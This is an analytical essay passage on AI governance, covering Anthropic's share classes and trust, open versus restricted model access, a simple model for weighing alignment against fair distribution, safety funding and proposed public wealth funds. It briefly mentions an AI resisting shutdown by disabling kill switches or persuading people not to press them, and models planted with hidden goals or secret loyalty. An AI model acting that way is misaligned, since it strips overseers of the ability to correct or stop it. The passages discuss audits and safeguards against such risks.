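Anthropic's structure divides control instead of profit. The company gave a group of outsiders, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the right to elect some of its directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust was to elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that the company's lawyer had to reassure investors and customers in 2023, after OpenAI's board failed to remove Sam Altman.

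Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, adds a second layer. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, the company has five classes of shares:

- Class A, which the public can buy, has one vote per share and a claim on profits.
- Class N is mainly for business partners and has almost no votes.
- Class T belongs to the trust, which uses it to elect and remove a majority of the board.
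- Class F is a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and belongs to a company of the seven co-founders.
- Class E gives other employees votes on a few matters.

Classes T, F and E carry no right to profits. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* notes that each founder gets one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four people can outvote all the public shareholders combined. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, but the directors it elects could.

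If Anthropic's founders always have more votes than public investors, those investors will find it hard to overrule the guardians of the company's mission, which should protect safety decisions from one source of pressure. Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (June 2026) reports on work from Harvard Law School about whether investors could overrule those guardians. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes the filing's warning that the company may make decisions that conflict with its financial interests "short, medium or long-term".

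It does much less to reduce pressure from rivals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its competitors unless it uses AI to speed up its own research, and that it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. This is the position of the second company in the example above, which would prefer that both companies stay safe but won't do so alone. Anthropic has also agreed to buy about $450 billion of cloud computing over seven to ten years and can't cancel most of those contracts, so it needs revenue no matter who elects its directors.

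The founders have pledged to give 80% of their shares to charity. This could weaken their financial motive to win, as a cap does, but only if they care less about the charities' money than about their own. The pledge also gives nothing to a rival company that loses. It does spread income more widely, although the founders choose how.

People inside the company could undo parts of this arrangement. Lichtenberg's (2026) *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* reports that the founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in their joint company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but the company can amend it, and Zvi says the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not one designed for AI safety. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that if someone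 else got hold of the trust's share, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit rules. Those rules leave directors a lot of discretion because they require balancing several interests.

The structure may keep a careful company careful, but it depends on a few people staying that way. This may worry anyone who fears that a handful of people will control the future, which Forethought's estimate suggests could happen.

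### Sharing the machines as well as the money

None of these arrangements gives the public any control over AI. O'Keefe and colleagues say that their clause distributes the profits from advanced AI but leaves control of the technology in private hands. *Democratising AI (2023)* likewise treats sharing profits as only one meaning of democratising AI, alongside letting more people use it, build it or decide how society governs it.

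Some people think wide access to AI matters more than shared income. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI*, says that concentrated power is the greatest risk from AI and that many competing systems would be safer than a few under tight control. He compares AI to the printing press, which Pope Alexander VI wanted to control fully in 1501 because it could spread evils as well as useful books. Printing soon helped spread the Reformation against his Church. Naam argues that defenders need powerful AI to protect their own computers, and that different companies' systems could check one another. He wants both competition between companies that keep their models private and *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run.

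Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a related argument in his essay *Personal Superintelligence* (2025). He contrasted giving everyone their own superintelligence with directing superintelligence centrally to do all valuable work, with people then living on a dole from its output. But he also wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly.

Nick Bostrom, who helped design the race model, gives the best-known argument for tighter control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make from glass, metal and a battery. Even if very few people wanted to destroy a city, some would do it, and he argues that civilisation could survive only with very effective policing and global governance. Bostrom doesn't say that AI is such a technology, and he recognises that the surveillance needed for this policing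 could make tyranny easier.

Suppose ten million people can use a powerful model, and one in a million of them tries to cause a catastrophe with it. If each of these ten attempts has a 1% chance of success, the chance of a catastrophe is almost 10%. Now suppose only 10,000 vetted people have access. If they are no more dangerous than the rest, the chance that one of them causes a catastrophe is about 0.01%. If there is also a 2% chance that whoever controls access uses it to seize power, the total risk is about 2%, so central control looks safer. But if broad access helped defenders so much that each attempt had only a 0.1% chance of success, the risk from broad access would fall to about 1%, and it would look safer than central control.

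Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. Naam expects software defence to win in the long run, although he thinks intrusions will get worse first. He points out that many current attackers trick private models into helping them, so keeping a model private doesn't prevent misuse. But a company can close an attacker's account or fix the weakness, whereas nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. Naam says he would change his mind if he believed a single model could pose a material risk of extinction, so he and Bostrom disagree less about principle than about whether AI is that dangerous.

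The race model gives another reason to distinguish the two kinds of sharing. Sharing the prize makes the leader more careful by lowering enmity, but sharing the technology with rivals also narrows the leader's advantage. If the lead falls from 0.2 to 0.1 while enmity (e) stays at 0.5, the leader's safety level falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues list shared discoveries among the ways to build trust between teams. Enough trust could make up for the smaller lead, but enmity would have to halve just to keep the risk the same.

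A society can also share income without sharing capability, or the reverse. It could restrict the most dangerous models to a few supervised laboratories and tax the laboratories' profits to pay everyone an equal dividend. Or it could let everyone download a model for free while the owners of the data centres that run it kept most of the money. The dividend would not stop the people who run the laboratories from abusing their position, and the free model would do little for someone who couldn't afford the computers to run it. A government that gets the dividend wrong can change it the following year, but only if the people who control the laboratories still let it collect the tax.

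## How to divide effort between the two problems

Researchers, donors and lawmakers have to decide how much time and money to give each problem, and their answers depend partly on how they think the two are related. One reason to deal with alignment first is that a society that loses control of its AI may never regain it. However, a small group that controls obedient AI might be just as hard to remove, and it could take over while everyone else was working on alignment.

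### Three strategies

People who think the two problems are one want to reform AI and institutions together. They reason that companies decide what AI systems do, so a company with harmful goals will use better training methods to pursue those goals more effectively. *Full-Stack Alignment* proposes changing both what companies earn money for and what their AI systems aim at, and O'Neill and colleagues would change the goal of the whole economy. But economic reform on this scale usually takes decades, and some experts think AI could transform the world within a few years.

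Others think the problems are distinct and alignment is more urgent, so people should solve it first and share the gains afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky's criticism of people who worry about corporations instead of AI fits this strategy, and Scott Alexander's picture of the future gives a reason for it. If misaligned AI kills everyone, plans for dividing its profits are worthless. If AI obeys, there may be so much wealth that even a tiny share would make anyone rich, and AI advisers could help design the taxes. This strategy works only if the people who control the AI are willing to share or somebody can still force them to.

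A third group thinks the problems are distinct but linked, and works on both. 80,000 Hours lists power-seeking AI systems and extreme power concentration as separate core problems, with gradual disempowerment as an emerging priority. Grietzer similarly pairs safety engineering with institutional reform. This group prefers measures that help with both problems, because such measures are useful whichever problem turns out to be worse.

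Even if the two problems are distinct, alignment doesn't necessarily come first. Schneier on Security separates them and still calls for taxes and antitrust enforcement now.

Each side accuses the other of distracting people. Yudkowsky says that people who bring up corporations are changing the subject. On the other side, Salvaggio (2026) complains in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* that OpenAI's plan for superintelligence focuses too much on possibility. Futurism contrasts the same plan with the nearly 48 million Americans who already struggle with hunger.

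These accusations are fair only where the two efforts compete for something scarce. A tax economist can't easily become a machine learning researcher, so her work on wealth funds takes little away from alignment. Lawmakers have a harder choice, because a committee that spends a year on who should own AI companies may not have time to require safety tests.

### A model with two numbers

Let p be the chance that alignment succeeds. Let d be how good the division of the gains would be if it did, from 0 (no better than losing control of AI) to 1 (ideal). If a future with misaligned AI is worth nothing, the expected value of the future is

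value = p × d

| Starting point | Value now | After adding 0.1 to p | After adding 0.1 to d |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.8, d = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.45 (gains 0.05) | 0.48 (gains 0.08) |
| p = 0.2, d = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.15 (gains 0.05) | 0.12 (gains 0.02) |

Adding 0.1 to p gains 0.1 × d, and adding 0.1 to d gains 0.1 × p. If both are equally hard to raise, raising the lower one gains more. In these examples, someone who thinks alignment will probably succeed should work on distribution, and someone who expects it to fail should work on alignment. The pessimist may care just as much about fairness, but she thinks there will probably be no gains to divide.

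The value of d also depends on the standard of fairness, so two people who agree on every fact about AI could still choose to work on different problems. Suppose p is 0.8, and AI makes the poorest person comfortable and ten people richer than most countries. Someone who wants only a guaranteed minimum might put d at 0.95. For her, raising d to 1 gains 0.04, while adding 0.1 to p gains 0.095. Someone who wants equal shares might put d at 0.3, in which case adding 0.1 to d gains 0.08 and adding 0.1 to p gains only 0.03.

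Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) uses a similar formula for the long-term future. It multiplies Surviving, the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, by Flourishing, the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill uses the same distinction to argue that avoiding catastrophe isn't enough, because the future could still fall far short of what is possible.

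*Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* gives an example in which we have an 80% chance of surviving but the future that follows achieves 10% of its potential. The expected value is 8%. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, and making every surviving future ideal would raise it to 80%. The second gain is 36 times the first. Raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every threat to survival.

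Flourishing covers much more than distribution, so these figures overstate the case for working on fair distribution. If unfair distribution caused a tenth of the shortfall, fixing it would raise flourishing from 10% to 19% and the expected value from 8% to 15.2%. That is still a larger gain than certain survival would bring, but both the tenth and the 10% are guesses. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view is that it is far less clear how to improve flourishing than how to improve the chance of survival.

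### Where the people and money are

The number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that technical AI safety had the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff in 2025, up from 300 in 2022, and that non-technical safety had about 500, up from 100. AI companies employ few of them. The columnist Parmy Olson (2026) writes in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

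Far fewer people work on how AI could concentrate power. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people working on it, not all of them full time, and of only one public round of grants, worth $4 million.

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders whose expected giving for the year totals about $1.85 billion, though this total counts some of the money twice.

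The same donors give much less to work on distribution than to work on safety. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call from Coefficient Giving for work on how AI affects health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries. The budget is $10 million to $30 million, at most 3% of what the funder plans to spend on safety.

AI companies have started to fund this work too. WBOC's *Anthropic AI Disruptions* reports that Anthropic has promised $200 million for research on economic policy and $150 million for a fellowship programme to spread AI's benefits across the United States. OpenAI has offered research grants of up to $100,000, plus up to $1 million in credits for its models. According to Manifund, the OpenAI Foundation treats AI's economic effects as part of its broader work on resilience but is developing a separate programme for them.

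The two fields are hard to compare because their boundaries are unclear. Coefficient Giving's safety budget includes $68 million for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress and is adding work on the economics of AI. Thousands of economists, tax officials and trade unionists work on distribution without mentioning AI, and governments already redistribute trillions of dollars. The neglected parts are narrower: stopping a few people from using AI to take power, and planning for an economy in which most wages have disappeared.

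### What an extra dollar does

Neglect matters because the first people in a field can usually take the easiest opportunities. Suppose the world spends $1 billion a year on alignment and $50 million on AI's effects on distribution, and that doubling the alignment budget would raise p by 0.02, while doubling the distribution budget would raise d by 0.02. If p is 0.8 and d is 0.5, doubling the alignment budget gains 0.010. Doubling the distribution budget gains 0.016 and costs a twentieth as much, so each extra dollar for distribution does 32 times as much good as one for alignment. Even if p is only 0.2, it does eight times as much.

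But the assumption that doubling either budget helps equally may be badly wrong. Another $50 million of research on wealth funds changes nobody's income unless a legislature acts on it, and the people who would lose money will spend more than that to stop the legislature from acting. If the extra $50 million raised d by only 0.0005, alignment would be the better use of money whether p was 0.2 or 0.8. The argument from neglect therefore depends on evidence that money can change the outcome, and there is very little such evidence for distribution.

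Money may soon limit this work less than staffing does. Coefficient Giving says staff time is already the main limit on what it can achieve, and Anthropic has made many potential donors rich. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the company was valued at $1.5 trillion when it went public, which made its founders' pledge to charity worth $112 billion. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch estimates that employees may have pledged another $23 billion and that the company could add about $53 billion.

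TechCrunch expects this money to go mainly to AI safety research and to groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. If a tenth of the $76 billion from employees and the company reached safety groups over ten years, they would receive $760 million a year. But the money may not arrive. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring, and the historian Benjamin Soskis told KSL that few technology executives have given away their whole fortunes.

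Such donations would also connect the two problems awkwardly, because groups meant to criticise AI companies would depend on those companies' share prices. Coefficient Giving tries to avoid this. Manifund notes that when it invests in AI companies, it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it supports.

### Which problem can wait

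People need to solve alignment before they give AI systems enough power to resist correction. Distribution has several deadlines, some later than others.

Cash payments can wait the longest because a government that controls its tax system can start them in any year, though it will need new taxes. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) start from the standard advice to raise revenue mainly from labour earnings and broad consumption taxes, but warn that AI could overturn today's assumptions about what to tax.

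Sharing ownership of companies becomes more expensive as they grow. A government could buy 5% of a company worth $100 billion for $5 billion, but the same stake would cost $75 billion if it waited until the company was worth $1.5 trillion.

Limits on power can't wait much longer than alignment, because nobody can impose them on a group that already controls the police and the army. They also take time to set up. Coefficient Giving argues that safety organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. The same is true of a new regulator. Solving alignment first and sharing the gains afterwards is therefore more reasonable for income than for power.

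### When one number changes the other

The formula assumes that raising p leaves d unchanged, and vice versa. But in the race model, sharing the prize made companies more careful. Suppose both numbers start at 0.5, which gives a value of 0.25. A sharing agreement that raises d to 0.6 would increase the value to 0.30 if p stayed the same, but to 0.33 if the agreement also raised p to 0.55.

Progress on alignment could also make distribution worse. 80,000 Hours points out that people who want power may hesitate to use AI for a takeover if they think it might turn on them. Reliable AI removes that fear. If alignment research raised p from 0.5 to 0.6 but lowered d from 0.5 to 0.4, the value would fall from 0.25 to 0.24. These figures are illustrative, but the risk gives alignment researchers a reason to care who will use their methods.

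A single developer with no rivals would have less reason to skimp on safety, so concentrating AI in one project might raise p and lower d. But 80,000 Hours warns that the struggle to become that developer would raise the stakes and could make everyone more reckless, in which case p might fall too.

Multiplying two averages is a less obvious mistake. Suppose two kinds of future are equally likely. In a careful one, p is 0.9 and d is 0.8, so its value is 0.72. In a reckless one, p is 0.3 and d is 0.2, so its value is 0.06. The true average is 0.39, but multiplying the average p by the average d gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Alignment succeeds mostly in the careful futures, where people also share the gains well, so d should be estimated only for futures in which alignment succeeds.

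Some alignment failures still leave gains to share, such as when an AI merely wastes electricity. Anyone who expects mild failures like this has more reason to work on distribution than the formula implies.

### From charity to kill switches

Some ways of sharing the gains provide only money, and others also provide power. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an article for Epoch AI, set aside how much tax a government would raise. They rank the main proposals by how much control each gives people over the companies and machines that produce the income, from least to most:

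- **Philanthropy.** Owners give money away voluntarily, and citizens control nothing.
- **Universal basic income.** The government pays everyone cash. Citizens influence companies only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate them.
- **A sovereign wealth fund.** The government owns shares and pays out the dividends. It can vote as a shareholder, and it still receives its dividends if the company moves abroad.
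- **Universal basic capital.** Each citizen owns shares, votes with them and receives the dividends directly.
- **Universal basic capital with kill switches.** Each citizen owns some of the machines and has a device that can direct them, shut them down or even destroy them.

The ranking is approximate, because a democratic fund that uses its votes aggressively may give people more control than millions of small shareholders who never coordinate.

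Trammell and Ho ask why a government should hand out capital instead of cash, since anyone with a basic income could buy shares with it. People might save too little, and a large fund might invest more cheaply. The most interesting reason is that selling shares can harm other people. If one person in a town sells her shares in a company to pay for a holiday, she loses a little influence, but if nearly everyone sells to the same buyer, that buyer controls the company, and even people who kept their shares are worse off. A rule against selling could prevent this.

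If robots did all the work, citizens with kill switches could put pressure on a government by shutting off their machines, much as workers do by striking. The idea sounds absurd, and Trammell and Ho warn that putting kill switches on critical infrastructure could be immensely dangerous. They include it to show how far control could go.

The same switches could help with alignment, since an AI trying to avoid being shut down would have to disable millions of them instead of one. But they would also give hackers millions of targets, and would be useless against an AI that could persuade people not to press them.

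### OpenAI's fund and Altman's earlier tax

In April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper that covers both problems. Gardels quotes its three principles in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*: share prosperity, reduce risks and give people wide access to AI. The paper's main proposal for sharing prosperity is a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI. Citizens could receive the returns directly. OpenAI's web page introducing the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls the ideas early and exploratory.

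The paper leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out how to pay for the fund, so it is impossible to say how much anyone would receive. The Decoder reports that the paper does propose several taxes, including higher taxes on the capital gains of the rich and taxes related to automated labour.

OpenAI's chief executive had made a more specific proposal five years earlier. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) called for an American Equity Fund. Each year, companies above a certain size would give it shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners would pay it 2.5% of the value of their land. Every adult citizen would receive money and shares. Altman preferred a tax in shares because companies can disguise profits, delay them or move them abroad, and because citizens who own shares gain when companies grow.

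If citizens kept all their shares, they would own about 22% of each company after ten years and half after about 27. The public's stake would eventually be as large as the one Bernie Sanders now proposes, but companies would have decades to adjust. But citizens could sell their shares, so their combined stake might never get near half.

Neither fund would make AI safer by itself. They might weaken support for safety rules, because a rule that lowered AI companies' share prices by 10% would also cut every citizen's payment. OpenAI's version has less of this problem, since it would also own shares in businesses that don't build AI.

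Futurism objects that the fund would tie people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts, when the government could expand programmes that already work, such as unemployment insurance. This is a good reason not to replace those programmes with a fund. But AI shares would probably be worth most if AI had taken most of the jobs, so a fund could usefully supplement the programmes.

### Half of every large AI company

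Senator Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would go much further. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) describes a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. Fortune (2026) reports that the tax would apply to AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI business first. At current prices the fund would be worth about $7 trillion, and a 5% annual dividend would pay everyone in America a little over $1,000 a year.

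The bill is also meant to give the public control. The president would nominate a seven-member commission from a bipartisan list, and the Senate would confirm it. The commission would vote the fund's shares and block harmful decisions. Sanders says Americans must be able to slow AI down. Fortune reports that about seven in ten Americans in a June survey supported transferring half the companies' stock.

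If the commission used this power to delay a dangerous model, the bill would help with alignment as well as distribution. But a delay that cut share prices by a fifth would cost the fund $1.4 trillion, or about $4,000 per American, so the commission would feel some of the same financial pressure as the present owners. Half the shares also don't guarantee half the votes. At Anthropic, for example, the founders' special share would let them outvote the public on general matters.

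Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, argues that the government can't keep using its shares both to regulate companies and to pay citizens. Technology companies pay small dividends because they reinvest their profits, and a 5% payout would be about ten times the usual rate. If the companies paid 0.5%, the government's fund would receive $35 billion a year, or about $100 per person. To pay the full 5%, it would have to sell 4.5% of its shares every year. In the first year, its stake would fall below the 50% it needs to block company decisions, and after ten years it would be about 32%.

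The commission could order larger dividends instead, but the companies would then have less to invest, and Cameron expects the seizure itself to reduce their value. He asks why a government that wants to regulate AI doesn't simply regulate it. That is a strong objection to using ownership as a safety measure, but a weaker one to public ownership in general, because a fund that paid out only what it received could keep its shares and votes, as long as people accepted much smaller cheques at first.

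Even if the finances work, the commissioners' power would be a danger. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* emphasises how large that power would be. 80,000 Hours warns that government oversight can make it harder for companies to seize power but easier for officials to do so. A president who controlled four of the seven commissioners would have a large say over every leading AI company, which might make it easier to carry out the kind of takeover that nonplus considers most likely. Staggered terms and court review would reduce the risk.

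### Five percent of Anthropic

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it would put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. The fund could donate to charities, pay particular groups of people directly or help workers affected by AI, but it may not use its shares to fund lobbying or political donations. In Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), the company explains that "bolder approaches may be needed" than its earlier research grants.

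At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the 5% is worth $75 billion, or about $9 for each person in the world or $220 for each American. If the company's value rose by half and the board added another 2% stake, the fund would be worth about $158 billion. That could do a lot for a few million people who lost their jobs, but it is much too small to replace wages across an economy.

The fund belongs to Anthropic, so it counts as philanthropy in Trammell and Ho's ranking. Elon Musk, who runs a rival company, recommended giving the shares directly to the public, which would bring the fund closer to universal basic capital.

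| Proposal | Type of scheme | What the public would get | Effect on alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's American Equity Fund | Between a sovereign wealth fund and universal basic capital | Cash and shares every year | None directly |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Sovereign wealth fund | Returns of unknown size | None directly, though the same paper calls for safeguards |
| Sanders's bill | Sovereign wealth fund with heavy use of votes | About $1,000 a year, if companies pay a 5% dividend | A commission could block or delay dangerous projects |
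| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Philanthropy | Whatever Anthropic decides to give | None directly, though it could pay for research |

OpenAI has also suggested that leading AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake. Cameron cites later reporting that Altman privately denied having such a plan. Such a stake would bring in some money but leave the companies' owners in control.

### Measures that may serve both

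Most of these proposals would share money without making AI safer. Some cheaper measures might help with alignment and with the distribution of power.

Outside audits are the best example. An auditor searching a model for hidden goals may find some that arose by accident in training and others that an employee planted to make the model secretly loyal to him. 80,000 Hours says these audits make it harder for both humans and AI systems to tamper with a model's objectives. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn finances, is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between rival AI laboratories.

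However, an audit's value is limited by the auditor's methods and access. A company that pays its own auditor, and can replace one who finds too many problems, may get a certificate without much scrutiny.

Limits on secret control address the same problem inside the company. Strong computer security makes it harder for employees to alter a model unnoticed and for outsiders to steal it. Laws that protect whistleblowers make it riskier for a chief executive to seek secret control, because any employee who learns of the plan could report it. These measures are also hard to abuse. 80,000 Hours prefers them to detailed studies of how a coup might work, which could give ambitious people ideas or start a scramble for power.

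Training AI to put the law before its operator's orders could also help with both problems, but somebody would have to decide what the AI should do when a government changes the law to help itself.

**Liability** makes companies pay for harm. Suppose a developer could spend $10 million to remove a 2% chance of an accident that would cost other people $1 billion. The expected harm is $20 million, so the spending is worthwhile for society, but a developer that isn't liable has no financial reason to prevent the accident. Full liability provides that reason and compensates the victims if the accident happens anyway. However, a developer with only $100 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $2 million and it still won't spend the $10 million. Requiring developers to carry insurance could solve this problem for ordinary accidents, but no insurer could pay for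 the loss of human control.

Liability also doesn't address most of the income problem. An accounting firm that replaces its staff with reliable software has caused no accident, and no audit will find a hidden goal in the software. The accountants need wages from other work, public payments or a share of the software's earnings. Donors who want to help with both problems can reasonably start with audits and whistleblower protection, but someone still has to work on taxes and ownership separately.
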